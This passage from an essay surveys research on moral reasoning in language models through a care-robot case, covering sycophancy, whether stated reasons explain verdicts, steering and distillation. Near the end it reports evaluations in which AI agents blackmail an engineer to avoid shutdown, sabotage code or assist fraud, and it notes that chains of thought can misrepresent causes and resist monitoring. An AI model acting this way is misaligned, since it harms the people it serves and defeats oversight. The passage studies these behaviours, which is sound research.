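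Other manipulations mix pressure with information. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) studied disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Adding persuasive language changed 10.0 to 12.1% of the verdicts, depending on the model. Narrators who criticised themselves tended to get more blame, while those who justified themselves aroused suspicion. But some of the added sentences had the narrator admit to a pattern of such behaviour, which is a new fact and may be a good reason to change the verdict.

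Few of these experiments also test whether a model changes its verdict when it should. Libert and colleagues' data-policy scenario tested this, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did badly.

### Training models to correct themselves

Two recent studies tried to train small models to revise better. In *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models* (January 2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama 3.2 models and Qwen3-4B, which have 1 to 4 billion parameters, to find what is wrong with a reply before rewriting it. For offensive language, the model looks for the offending words. For subtler cases, it works out what actions the reply implies, what would follow from them, and which moral concerns they violate. On a set of harmful replies, combining both procedures removed the harm in 90 to 94% of cases, compared with 51 to 60% when the researchers simply asked for a correction.

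They also checked whether the corrections used the diagnoses. When they replaced the diagnosed actions with random ones, the rewritten replies kept more of the original problem (similarity to it rose from 0.66 to 0.72). This is modest evidence that changing one part of a written analysis changes what depends on it, as a moral map requires. However, the task is much easier than Mr Johnson's because the error is already in the text and no new fact arrives. On the questions about stereotypes, the right correction was to say there was not enough information, so a model that always said so would have scored perfectly.

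In the Google DeepMind paper *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (October 2026) rewarded a small Gemma 4 model for arguing well about dilemmas from classic novels, with the model itself judging which arguments were better. Afterwards, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of ambiguous cases, down from 14.3%. But its moral sycophancy, which is how often it sides with whoever is telling the story when it hears the same conflict from each side, fell only from 45.3% to 44.0%. A model that does this would tell the night nurse that she was right to sedate Mr Johnson, and tell his daughter that the nurse was wrong.

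The trained model also accepted the user's framing more often, in 7.5% of posts instead of 5.2%, and a larger model that rescored the answers confirmed the increase. Showing the untrained model four well-chosen examples lowered sycophancy to 26.8% but raised acceptance of the framing to 29.0%. This may be the most worrying figure for revising a map, because someone who asks how much sedative will control Mr Johnson's aggression has already described the case, and if the model accepts that description, nothing prompts a question about his arm.

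The training material may not have helped. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used a logic program to keep only dilemmas in which no action could satisfy both duties, because otherwise the model could have earned its reward with easy compromises. That makes sense for teaching a model to argue, but it means that none of the 156 dilemmas had an option like pain relief for the model to find.

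## Whether stated reasons explain the verdict

Revising Mr Johnson's map helps only if the map affects what the robot does. Suppose the robot recommends sedation and writes that Mr Johnson is endangering people nearby. That is a justification, because it gives a reason why the verdict is right. An explanation would identify what led the robot to that verdict. If the robot chose sedation because the care plan happened to mention it first, the danger to other people might still justify the choice, but the explanation would be the order of the care plan, which is no justification for sedating him.

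A faithful explanation cites what produced the verdict, while a plausible one cites something that could well have produced it. If the danger Mr Johnson poses produced the recommendation, the nurse's news about his left arm should change it. But if the wording of the care plan produced it, the robot might accept everything she says, correct its map and still recommend sedation.

### The sceptic's argument

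A sceptic about moral maps can argue as follows:

1. A language model can write a good justification for either side of most moral dilemmas.
2. It could therefore have written a good justification whatever produced its verdict, so the justification is weak evidence of what did.
3. A moral map is a justification set out in rows and links.
4. Therefore a readable map may be decoration, attached to a verdict that something else produced.

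The first premise has good support. Wang and Koch found that models that had adopted a planted position often kept it even after reading an argument for their original view. Readers also have trouble telling whether a person or a language model wrote a justification. In *A moral Turing test*, participants did better than chance at this but were right less than 75% of the time, and in particularly hard moral cases they favoured the models' justifications.

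Bayes' rule shows how weak the evidence in the second premise is. Let W be the hypothesis that the map did the work, D the hypothesis that it is decoration, and G the observation that the map is good. Then

P(W | G) / P(D | G) = [P(G | W) / P(G | D)] × [P(W) / P(D)].

Suppose a model writes a good moral map 95% of the time when the map determines its verdict and 90% of the time when it does not. Someone who starts out 50% confident that the map determines the verdict should become about 51% confident after seeing a good map. These numbers are invented, but the change will be similarly small for any model that writes good maps about as often in both cases.

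The argument shows only that a map's quality can't settle whether the verdict depends on the map. A better test is one that a map would usually fail if the verdict didn't depend on it, such as changing an entry and checking whether the verdict changes appropriately. Suppose this happens 80% of the time when the verdict depends on the map and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If we initially thought there was a 50% chance that the verdict depends on the map, passing the test once should raise that to 80%.

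The sceptic also needs to consider when the model writes the map, because the map can be a cause of the verdict only if the model writes it first. It can be a cause even if the model could have written a different one. A map written after the verdict may still report the cause correctly.

### Holding a model to its reasons

One reply to the sceptic is that giving a reason has implications for other cases. If the robot sedates Mr Johnson because he endangers people, it should be less ready to sedate a resident who struggles just as hard but can't hurt anyone. Snoswell and colleagues, citing the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, hold that justifications are valuable only if they express considerations that the agent would treat as equally binding in similar cases. Other people can then predict what the agent will do and cooperate with it. None of the 69 papers they surveyed investigated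 whether a model's justifications had grounded its verdicts.

They propose looking for four marks of a reasonable agent: its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, it can justify them with adequate reasons, it is consistent across morally similar situations, and its mistakes are reasonable. They want the justifications to be accurate explanations of the verdicts as well as good arguments for them. To assess the quality of the justifications, they would divide moral justification into steps and compare models with human experts at each step. They would use several moral theories because there is no definitive way to choose among them.

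They also hope to collect many examples of good moral reasoning, train a second model to recognise it, and use that model's scores to train others. This could well improve the arguments. But a scorer given only the text will rate a moral map that had no effect on the verdict as highly as one that determined it, so the training might further support the sceptic's first premise.

Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors make a related demand in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, the 2026 *Nature* paper that drew the distinction between moral performance and moral competence. They want evaluators to look for evidence of both. In a passage that UAB Reporter quotes, they say proof of competence is probably "the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". Nobody can test a model on every organ allocation it might help decide, but if its answers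 depend on the right considerations, there is some reason to expect good answers in untested cases.

They recommend adversarial tests, which are designed to expose a model's errors, alongside confirmatory ones. Okdiario's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta*, a Spanish press account, describes one such test, in which a father donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The case superficially resembles incest, but the moral considerations are different. A model that condemned it as incest would probably be reacting to associated words. Unusual cases are useful because a model is less likely to have seen a ready-made answer during training.

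Consistency across cases can show that a consideration affects verdicts, but it can't rule out other influences. The robot might respond correctly to every change in danger and still favour whichever option it read first. Wasson and colleagues found that swapping the order of two situations usually changed a model's ranking of wrongs. If reversing the options would have changed a verdict, a map that lists only harm, refusal and trust is at best an incomplete explanation of it.

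### Reasons before the verdict and after it

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (May 2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, compared reasons that models wrote before deciding with reasons they wrote afterwards. In each scenario, a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose which of two groups to save. The researchers wrote 640 versions, varying the number of people and their age, gender, social status and fitness. They tested models from several developers, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B, most of which now have successors.

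Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the reasons in each response into 16 types, and its sorting agreed fairly well with the researchers' own on a sample. Eight types count as consequentialist, such as saving the most lives or saving the people who will contribute most to society. The other eight count as deontological, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable. The researchers subtracted the share of deontological reasons from the share of consequentialist ones, so scores range from −1 (all deontological) to 1 (all consequentialist). When the groups differed in size, they also measured what share of the possible extra lives a model saved.

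| What differed between the groups | Reasons first: score | Decision first: score | Reasons first: extra people saved | Decision first: extra people saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.364 | 0.576 | 78% | 61% |
| Gender | −0.143 | −0.003 | 82% | 67% |
| Social status | −0.042 | 0.103 | 77% | 63% |
| Fitness | 0.028 | 0.243 | 80% | 65% |
| All cases | 0.052 | 0.230 | 79% | 64% |

Samway and colleagues conclude that chains of thought tend to favour deontological principles, while explanations given after the verdict shift towards consequentialist ones. The shift is clear, but the claim about chains of thought is too strong. Averaged over all cases, reasons written before the verdict were slightly more consequentialist than deontological, at about 53% to 47%. Deontological reasons were more common only in the gender and social status cases.

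The researchers suggest that a model which decides first relies on associations between kinds of people and outcomes, then constructs a consequentialist defence. That explanation would be unfaithful, but the order changed the decisions as well as the reasons, so the results are also consistent with faithful explanations. In a choice between one doctor and five criminals, for example, a model that decides first may pick the doctor and cite her future contribution, while a model that reasons first may conclude that all lives count equally and save the five. Each explanation could accurately report what led to the decision. A fairer comparison would use only the cases in which a model made the same decision in both orders.

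Samway and colleagues also checked whether models that often gave a certain reason made the decisions one would expect from it. These correlations were generally stronger for reasons written before the decision, which they take as a sign that such reasons are more faithful. Because the comparison was between models, it cannot show that the reason in a particular response produced that response's decision, and the researchers do not claim causation. The results also show a problem with the two categories, since treating everyone equally counts as deontological, but models that gave this reason more often saved the larger group more often, presumably because counting each person equally favours the five.

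The large change in decisions is perhaps the more useful result for Yaacov's design. Asking for reasons first raised the share of extra people saved by 15 percentage points, so writing the reasons probably affected the decisions. Each stated reason may still not have had the effect a reader would expect, and *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that it often does not. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a chain of thought can systematically misrepresent what caused an answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues extended the finding in 2025 to models trained to reason, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that the chain of thought of its newest model had become harder to monitor.

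### Mature language and mismatched choices

In a March 2026 study, Kasat and colleagues asked whether language models reason morally or have only learned to sound as if they do. They tested 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek R1, on six classic dilemmas, such as one about a man who could steal a drug to save his wife. Each model answered every dilemma under three kinds of prompt, producing more than 600 responses. Other language models then assigned each response to one of Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. In Kohlberg's theory, people at the lowest stages reason about punishment and self-interest, those in the middle about social expectations and rules, and those at the highest about abstract principles.

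The two highest stages accounted for 86% of the responses, compared with roughly 20% among human adults, who mostly reason at stage 4. The average stage ranged only from 5.28 to 5.61 across dilemmas, and asking models to reason step by step made no significant difference. Kasat and colleagues interpret this as "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught models to speak like mature moral reasoners without the development that such speech normally reflects.

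The results show how models talk about dilemmas, but they are poor evidence of what produces the verdicts. A model that learns from philosophy books need not pass through the stages of childhood first. During training, human raters and the models that stand in for them may also reward appeals to dignity and rights, so a high score on Kohlberg's scale may show only that training worked as intended. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge this possible circularity. However, their data don't support their claim that models give "logically indistinguishable" responses to different dilemmas, because they compared the stages assigned to the responses rather than the arguments in them. A person who always appealed to rights might be placed at the same stage for their responses to a theft, a lie and a broken promise, even if they treated the three quite differently.

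The comparison between stated reasoning and chosen action bears more directly on whether the reasons explain the choice. Overall the two were strongly associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1), but in some models the reasoning belonged to stage 5 or 6 while the choice fitted stage 3 or 4 better. The mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and the largest Qwen3 model. But Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and someone at almost any stage could argue for or against stealing the drug, so assigning a stage to a choice requires an assumption about which reasons go with it.

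A match also proves little, because a model that decided first and then composed a suitable defence would produce one too. The researchers propose a harder test, using pairs of dilemmas in which the most impressive-sounding response conflicts with the correct action. This might expose a model whose choices follow the rhetoric, although one that rationalises well enough could still pass.

### Switching theories along the way

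In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B each judge 1,200 short scenarios in four written steps: identify the issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate from multiple perspectives, and reach a judgement. For each step, GPT-OSS-120B divided 100 points among five moral theories, including Kantian ethics, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The theory with the most points counted as dominant in that step.

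The dominant theory changed between consecutive steps 55.4 to 57.7% of the time, depending on the model, and only 16.4 to 17.8% of responses kept the same dominant theory throughout. This is weak evidence that models pick whichever theory is convenient, because the dominant theory at a step typically had only about 35 of the 100 points, so a small change of emphasis could count as a switch. The switching also wasn't random, since only about 4% of responses would have kept the same theory throughout if the scorer had picked one of three by chance at each step. Nor is switching a fault in itself. Yaacov, for example, wants his system to consider Mr Johnson's case from several perspectives.

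Another of their experiments suggests that restricting a model to one theory can make its verdicts worse. Six OpenAI models judged 100 scenarios, with or without the written steps, and either chose their own theories or used one that the researchers assigned. They agreed with the benchmark's answers 60.8% of the time when they wrote the steps and chose freely, and between 53.4% and 54.0% of the time in the other three conditions. The written steps therefore seem to affect verdicts. However, the figures for assigned theories are averages over all five theories, so they include scenarios that the assigned theory suited badly.

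Huang and colleagues also report a "faithfulness" score, but they use the word to mean whether the text justifies each switch of theory, and the score seems unreliable even as a measure of that. It averaged 0.191 for Llama. Responses with no switches, 17.7% of the total, automatically scored 1, so the rest must have averaged less than 0.02. Yet human annotators found the switches logically justified in 94.4% of 90 judgements. They also rated responses with and without switches as almost equally coherent.

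The researchers challenged 40 responses from Llama and Qwen in three ways each. The model changed or modified its position in 88.3% of the challenges to responses that switched theories, compared with 68.3% for the others. This difference is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.015 suggests, because each response contributed three results that are probably related. Even if the difference is real, it only shows how firmly a model keeps to its position, and a model can keep firmly to a verdict that its stated reasons did not produce.

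### Altering the model from inside

The second reply to the sceptic is that researchers don't have to rely on the text. They can find where a model represents a moral concept, change that representation and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, the representation can at least affect the verdict.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (January 2026), Yu, Yi and colleagues did this for five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They used 14 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Half of the models had only been pretrained. At every layer of each model, they computed the average difference in internal activity between about 200 scenarios for each concern and other scenarios. Sauter and Schirmer had used the same kind of difference to study sensitivity to context. Researchers call such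 a difference a direction.

These directions also distinguished Reddit posts that people had labelled as about each concern. All five did so in all seven models that had only been pretrained, though the weakest did only slightly better than chance. This supports Lazar's belief that models acquire some moral understanding before post-training. Further training strengthened some directions and weakened others. In Llama 3.1 8B it made the care direction more distinct, while in Qwen2.5 7B it made all five less distinct.

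The researchers then added or subtracted each direction while the models answered a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, adding more of a direction steadily raised the model's score for that concern, and subtracting it lowered the score. They had chosen the layer where each model responded best, which slightly inflates this figure. They also used a method that splits a model's internal activity into many narrower features. In Llama 3.1 8B, some care-related features respond to physical suffering and others to emotional distress. In 17 of the 20 combinations they tested, steering with ten such features moved scores more than steering with the whole direction.

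This is good evidence that models have internal representations of moral concepts and that changing them affects answers. But a questionnaire about how much care matters doesn't test conflicts between care and other values. If the change raises the questionnaire score for care, the model might be giving care more weight, rating whatever it reads as involving more suffering, or agreeing more readily with sentences about compassion. In the weighted sum for Mr Johnson, the first would change a weight, the second would change the options' scores, and the third would change neither.

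Shi (2026) studied verdicts a little more directly in *Rule vs. Consequence*, asking Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B whether various actions were acceptable. Some questions mentioned a rule ("Given the social rule that...") and others mentioned outcomes ("Considering the outcomes and effects on those involved..."). Shi found one direction that tracked which kind of question the model was given and another that tracked whether the right answer was "acceptable". The two directions were almost unrelated, so the models were not simply treating questions about rules as stricter.

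For questions that mentioned a rule and whose correct answer was "acceptable", pushing Qwen along the first direction typically multiplied the odds of that answer by seven or eight. In a comparison at lower strength, pushing in two random directions had a little under half the effect. Many judgements were too lopsided for the change in odds to reverse, and overall accuracy rose only from 61.3 to 65.0%. Removing both the first and second directions had almost no effect. Shi infers that the directions are sufficient to shift judgements but not necessary for making them, perhaps because the model represents the same information in several places.

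Shi is appropriately cautious in claiming only that the models are sensitive to the style of a moral question. On 32 newly written questions, a classifier using the models' internal activity identified the style 59.4% of the time, compared with 75% for a simple keyword search. On neutral prompts, the first direction also had almost no correlation (−0.056) with whether a model reasoned about rules or outcomes. A model may therefore register that a question mentions a rule without using the rule in its reasoning.

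Huang and colleagues' work on Llama and Qwen supports the same caution. They could partly predict from a model's internal activity which theories GPT-OSS-120B would identify in a step, but they measured that activity just after the model had written the step. A model that has just written about consequences will presumably retain some trace of the topic, whether or not consequences decide its verdict. Steering also had different effects on the two models. Without it, responses that kept to one theory were slightly more accurate than those that switched, by 2.8 points in Qwen and 1.3 in Llama. With steering, this advantage grew to 4.0 points in Qwen, but in Llama the responses that switched became more accurate by 0.2 points. The researchers compressed the steered models but not the unsteered ones, so compression may account for some of these small changes.

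### A test for weighing

A model could represent refusal without weighing it against harm. To show that it weighs the two, researchers would have to change how much refusal counts and find that the model's verdicts follow the pattern weighing predicts. In Mr Johnson's case, giving refusal less weight should move full sedation ahead of waiting, with which it was previously tied, and leave light sedation in first place. The change should not affect the verdict in a case where nobody refuses anything.

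The same experiment could test the map. If the model's verdicts changed as predicted and its map gave refusal less importance, the map would probably reflect what was driving the verdicts. If the verdicts changed but the map still gave refusal great importance, the map would be unfaithful. If the map changed but the verdicts didn't, the researchers would have found something that controls how the model writes about refusal but not its verdicts. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Shi tested this, but their methods for finding and altering directions could be a starting point.

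A simpler version requires no access to the model's internals. Researchers could delete the row about refusal from a finished map, ask the model to continue, and compare the verdicts. Chen and colleagues did something similar when they replaced a model's diagnosis of a harmful reply with a random one and got a worse correction. But a model can also follow an altered map because it treats the text as an instruction. In that case, a changed verdict would show that the map can control the verdict, even if the model would have decided on some other basis without it. That may be enough for Yaacov's purposes.

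### People make up reasons too

One might object that this asks more of a model than anyone asks of a person. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Most people picked a pair towards the right, but nobody mentioned its position when asked why. People often confabulate in this way, sincerely giving reasons that did not produce their choices. If Mr Johnson's carers do it too, it seems unfair to reject a robot because its stated reasons may not be the real ones.

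The objection is right that an unfaithful justification can still be useful. A doctor who reads the robot's map can check whether Mr Johnson is dangerous and whether a lower dose would work without knowing what led the robot to write it. Many institutions assess people's decisions this way. An appeal court, for example, can decide whether a judge's stated reasons support her ruling without knowing what she was thinking. So a care home can accept justifications that are good but possibly unfaithful if it uses the robot only as an adviser and has someone competent check each recommendation.

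Stated reasons that don't explain the verdict are a bigger problem if the robot acts alone, because staff then have to predict what it will do in cases nobody has checked. A person's stated reason often helps with such predictions, even if it began as a rationalisation. If a carer tells her colleagues that she waited because Mr Johnson deserves respect, they can hold her to it, and she may wait next time partly for that reason. A language model that starts the next case without a record of the last one can't be guided by the reason it gave. Yaacov's system could store its maps and consult them, which would help provided the stored reasons influenced its later verdicts.

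The hidden influences on carers' decisions also vary from one carer to another. One may be too quick to sedate when she is tired and another when a relative is watching, and their colleagues may notice. If a care company installs copies of one model in fifty homes, and that model favours whichever treatment is listed first in the care plan, all fifty copies will make the same mistake, and each will produce a well-written map that leaves out the care plan.

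## Training a fast model on the results of deliberation

A care robot often has no time to write a moral map. Suppose a full map of Mr Johnson's case, with its objections and attempted compromises, takes 2,000 tokens, and the model writes 50 tokens a second. The robot would begin to act after 40 seconds, and Mr Johnson may have hurt someone by then. Deliberation also takes too much computation for small matters that come up hundreds of times a day, such as whether to knock before entering a room. Yaacov compares such conduct to etiquette.

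Yaacov proposes distillation, training a smaller or faster model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of a larger or slower one (the teacher). The teacher deliberates about many cases in advance, and the student learns to go straight from a case to a response. Yaacov also imagines students for narrow jobs such as surgical triage or drone deliveries. These students would handle fewer kinds of situation and so have fewer chances to go wrong. He accepts that the approach depends on a stable domain and a reliable teacher. Even a domain that looks stable, such as a care home, can change overnight if a resident breaks an arm.

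### Three kinds of training material

Yaacov suggests that the student could learn from moral maps, from descriptions of situations paired with responses, or from a mixture. He notes that the choice affects how well the student generalises, how easily people can interpret it and how robust it is, but does not work out how the options differ.

A student that learned to produce maps would be the easiest to correct, because a nurse could point to the row it got wrong. But writing out the whole map would make it nearly as slow as the teacher. It could instead output one number for each consideration, which would take a fraction of a second but leave out the arguments. If the student took a map as its input, something else would have to draw the map while Mr Johnson was struggling.

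Training on descriptions paired with responses would produce the fastest student but give it the least information. Suppose the teacher deliberates about 1,000 agitated residents and recommends light sedation for 950 of them and pain relief for the 50 who turn out to be in pain. A student that always chose light sedation would agree with the teacher 95% of the time without learning anything about pain. Engineers could add more cases of pain, but only if they had already thought of that exception.

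With a mixture, the student might write one short line before acting, such as "resisting, cause unknown". That would take well under a second and could prompt a carer to look for the cause. The risk is that whoever designs these short sketches decides in advance what they leave out. Still, a mixture seems the most promising option for Mr Johnson, because the failure in his case was that nobody had asked why he was resisting. The student also needs some way to recognise an unfamiliar case, because that is a reason to slow down or call somebody even in an emergency.

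### Whose reasons does the teacher reconstruct?

Yaacov concedes that the student model cannot justify its own acts, but he says the teacher model "retains the capacity to reconstruct the reasoning behind each decision". Suppose the student sedates Mr Johnson lightly, and an hour later his daughter asks why. The teacher then deliberates about the case and writes a moral map that cites the danger to other people and the low dose.

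That map may show that the act was right, which could be most of what the daughter wants to know. It may even explain the act indirectly. A paramedic may follow a protocol out of habit without remembering the committee's reasons for it, but those reasons are still part of why she acts as she does. Similarly, if the student learned from cases the teacher decided by weighing danger against dignity, that weighing is part of how the student came to act as it did.

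However, the student may have learned to respond to something other than the reasons in the teacher's maps. If dangerous residents in the training cases usually shouted, the student may have learned to respond to shouting. It would then sedate a harmless resident who was singing loudly, and nobody who had read the teacher's maps would have expected it. The teacher's reconstruction comes from a different model's reasoning after the act, so it is not by itself a faithful explanation of why the student acted.

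This matters most when the student makes a mistake. If staff tell the teacher what the student did and ask for the reasons, it can probably supply some, because models can argue for either side of most dilemmas. It would be safer to give the teacher only the facts the student had, without the student's choice, and ask what it would have done. If the teacher chooses pain relief, the staff have found an error. If it agrees with the student, they learn less, because the student that always chooses sedation would usually pass this check too. Yaacov's claim is reasonable if "reasoning" means a justification, but too strong if it means whatever produced the decision.

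### A small model that learns to write reasons

The nearest published experiment to Yaacov's proposal is by Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*. They first looked for the best way to get a teacher to reason. They tested 12 open models with 3 to 123 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Olmo and Phi families, most of which now have successors. The models answered two-way questions from four datasets:

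- Value Kaleidoscope asks whether a value supports or opposes an action, for example whether the right to work supports rejecting a job offer at the last minute (the expected answer is that it does).
- UniMoral contains everyday dilemmas with the choices that particular people made.
- The deontology part of ETHICS tests judgements about duties and rules.
- MoralCoT has 148 short stories about matters such as jumping a queue.

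Some prompts asked only for an answer, others asked the model to reason first, and a third kind told it to reason with a list of values from psychology and an ethical theory. Chakraborty and colleagues tried all 32 combinations of four lists and eight theories on two models, and average accuracy ranged only from 59.1% to 62.7%. The best combination paired Shalom Schwartz's ten universal values with care ethics, which emphasises empathy and responsibilities within relationships. The researchers also compared six general strategies, such as considering each person affected. The best was "first-principles reasoning", in which the model set out the basic facts, identified the conflict, and said which factors mattered most and least.

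Asking for reasons raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points over asking only for an answer. Using the values and care ethics raised it by 3.7 points, and first-principles reasoning by 7.3. Naming an ethical theory therefore added almost nothing to asking for reasons. First-principles reasoning is also the strategy closest to drawing a map and weighing its entries, so its larger gain is encouraging for Yaacov. Moral structure did not always improve accuracy, though Chakraborty and colleagues say it does so consistently. On Value Kaleidoscope, Olmo-32B scored 75.4% when it answered immediately, but 71.4% with values and care ethics and 73.2% with first-principles reasoning.

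Accuracy also means different things in different datasets. In one example, a doctor has one organ to transplant and must choose between a child and a renowned scientist. The prompt describes a retired person who often reflects on the importance of knowledge, and the expected answer is the scientist. A model that gives that answer has predicted what someone with those views would choose. Such predictions help in learning a community's weights, but they don't show that the choice is justified.

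For the distillation, the teachers were Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large, and the student was Llama 3.2 3B. The teachers wrote out their reasoning and a verdict for each training case. The student then learned to reproduce that text by minimising

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) + 0.5 × C.

Here x is the case, yₜ is token t of the teacher's text, and y₍<ₜ₎ is the text before it. The first term falls as the student gives the teacher's next token a higher probability. C is a penalty that grows when the student's reasoning differs in meaning from the teacher's, to train the student to do more than copy phrases.

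The researchers trained the student model on 40,000 cases from Value Kaleidoscope, 18,164 from ETHICS and 882 from UniMoral. Before this training, with first-principles prompts, the student scored 55.6% on Value Kaleidoscope, 53.7% on ETHICS (not far above guessing) and 62.9% on UniMoral. These scores were 11 to 23 points below the larger Llama's. Distillation improved the student's accuracy on all three datasets, with the largest gains for first-principles reasoning, and closed much of the gap with the larger Llama.

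This shows that a small model can learn to do better on new questions of a familiar kind. The test questions came from the same datasets as the training cases, so they don't show how the student handles an unfamiliar kind of problem. The MoralCoT stories could have tested this, but the researchers didn't use them for this part of the study. They also compared the student with the same model before this training. A fairer comparison would have been a student trained on the same cases with only the verdicts, because seeing 40,000 correct answers might help a good deal even without reasons.

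The student also still writes its reasoning before it answers. It deliberates with less compute, whereas Yaacov wants a student that acts without deliberating. A 3-billion-parameter model can write a few hundred tokens quickly, so the difference may not matter for a robot that has five seconds to decide, but it would matter for one that has half a second.

### Rewarding a theory's verdicts and its vocabulary

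Another way to train a small model is to let it write its own reasoning and reward the results. An and Du (2025), in *MoralReason*, did this with Qwen3-4B-Base. They took 680 scenarios on which people disagree and had Claude Sonnet 4 reason about each one as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, choosing an action each time. They kept 171 scenarios in which the theories diverged, and used 119 for training and 50 for testing. In one scenario, a wounded enemy soldier cannot fight now but soon will. Claude chose to kill him when reasoning as a utilitarian, but refused when reasoning as a deontologist or a virtue ethicist.

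The researchers trained a separate model for each theory. For each scenario, the model wrote four answers, and training made the higher-scoring answers in each group more likely. An answer earned 3 points for choosing the theory's action, lost 1 point for choosing the other action, and lost 3 points if its choice was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each word on a list associated with the theory, up to 2 points.

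An and Du set this maximum so that a model could not gain by using the right words while choosing the wrong action. This works because such an answer scores at most −1 + 2 = 1 point, while a correct choice without any of the words scores 3. But a correct choice with plenty of the words scores 5. If all four answers choose correctly, their scores differ only because of vocabulary, so the training favours whichever answer sounds most utilitarian. The reward does not depend on whether the reasoning led to the choice.

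The prompts for the 50 test scenarios did not mention any theory. Each model received an alignment score for each of the three theories, and the three scores add up to 1. Training for utilitarianism raised the utilitarian score from 0.207 to 0.964, and training for deontology raised the deontological score from 0.207 to 0.657. Training for virtue ethics did not raise the virtue ethics score above its initial 0.586. The researchers report the best score each model reached during training, measured on the test scenarios. This favors the deontological model, whose score peaked halfway through training and then declined.

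The 0.964 is also less dramatic than it looks, because the formula exaggerates differences in how well the choices fit each theory. The score for theory f is exp(sᶠ/τ) divided by the sum of the same expression for all three theories, where sᶠ is the share of choices that fit f and τ is a constant the researchers choose. With τ = 0.1, for example, a model whose choices fitted utilitarianism 90% of the time and each of the other theories 50% of the time would score about 0.965 for utilitarianism.

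The utilitarian result is still good evidence that a model trained on only 119 scenarios can extend a pattern of verdicts to new ones from the same collection. The verdicts follow Claude's version of utilitarianism, which many utilitarians would reject. They could point out that armies that kill the wounded give their enemies a reason to do the same. An and Du also trained each model to follow one theory, whereas Yaacov's student would have to reproduce judgements that weigh several considerations.

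### Teaching Claude the reasons

Anthropic uses a related method to train its public models. Fortune (2026) describes Anthropic's earlier constitution for Claude as a simple list of principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response. Kundu and colleagues (2023) tested whether one general principle, roughly to do what is best for humanity, could replace such a list. It worked fairly well for the largest models, though specific principles still gave finer control over particular harms.

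*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic published in January, puts more emphasis on explanation. Anthropic favours good values and judgement over strict rules, and explains the rules that remain. It wants Claude to understand its situation so well that it "could construct any rules we might come up with itself". Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) reports that the company uses the text to generate training data and to rank responses. The constitution's hard constraints, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons, resemble Yaacov's moral threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the document.

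Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, measured what such training achieves. They used fictional scenarios that tempt an AI agent to do something unethical, such as blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and recorded how often it gave in. They trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of example:

| Training examples | Rate of giving in |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
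| Similar scenarios, in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the AI behaves well and discusses its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| The same with nearly three times as much text | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas, using far less text | about 1% |

The second and third rows suggest that giving reasons helps, because the AI behaves well in both sets of examples, but they may not isolate the effect of the reasons. To get examples with more ethical reasoning, the researchers gave Claude extra instructions, which they removed before training. The most effective instructions also told Claude to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, so the examples may have taught those policies as well as giving reasons.

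The last row comes closest to Yaacov's teacher and student. Claude drafted an answer to a user's dilemma, reread it alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. The model then trained on the final version and learned to give that kind of answer directly. Without the rewriting step, the model gave in 19% of the time. The teacher was the same model with more time. The training carried over from giving advice to acting as an agent, which is a much bigger change than moving to new questions from the same dataset.

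A model trained on examples too close to a test can pass the test and still misbehave elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone in it. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios. Similarly, a care home that tested its student only on agitated residents could be misled about how the student would behave in other situations.

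In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which the researchers take as evidence that the models had partly internalised it. But training on more text would probably improve both, so the correlation is weak evidence that one depends on the other. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

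All these figures come from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and are based on a limited set of invented situations. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* was still reporting cases in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

### How to tell whether the structure transferred

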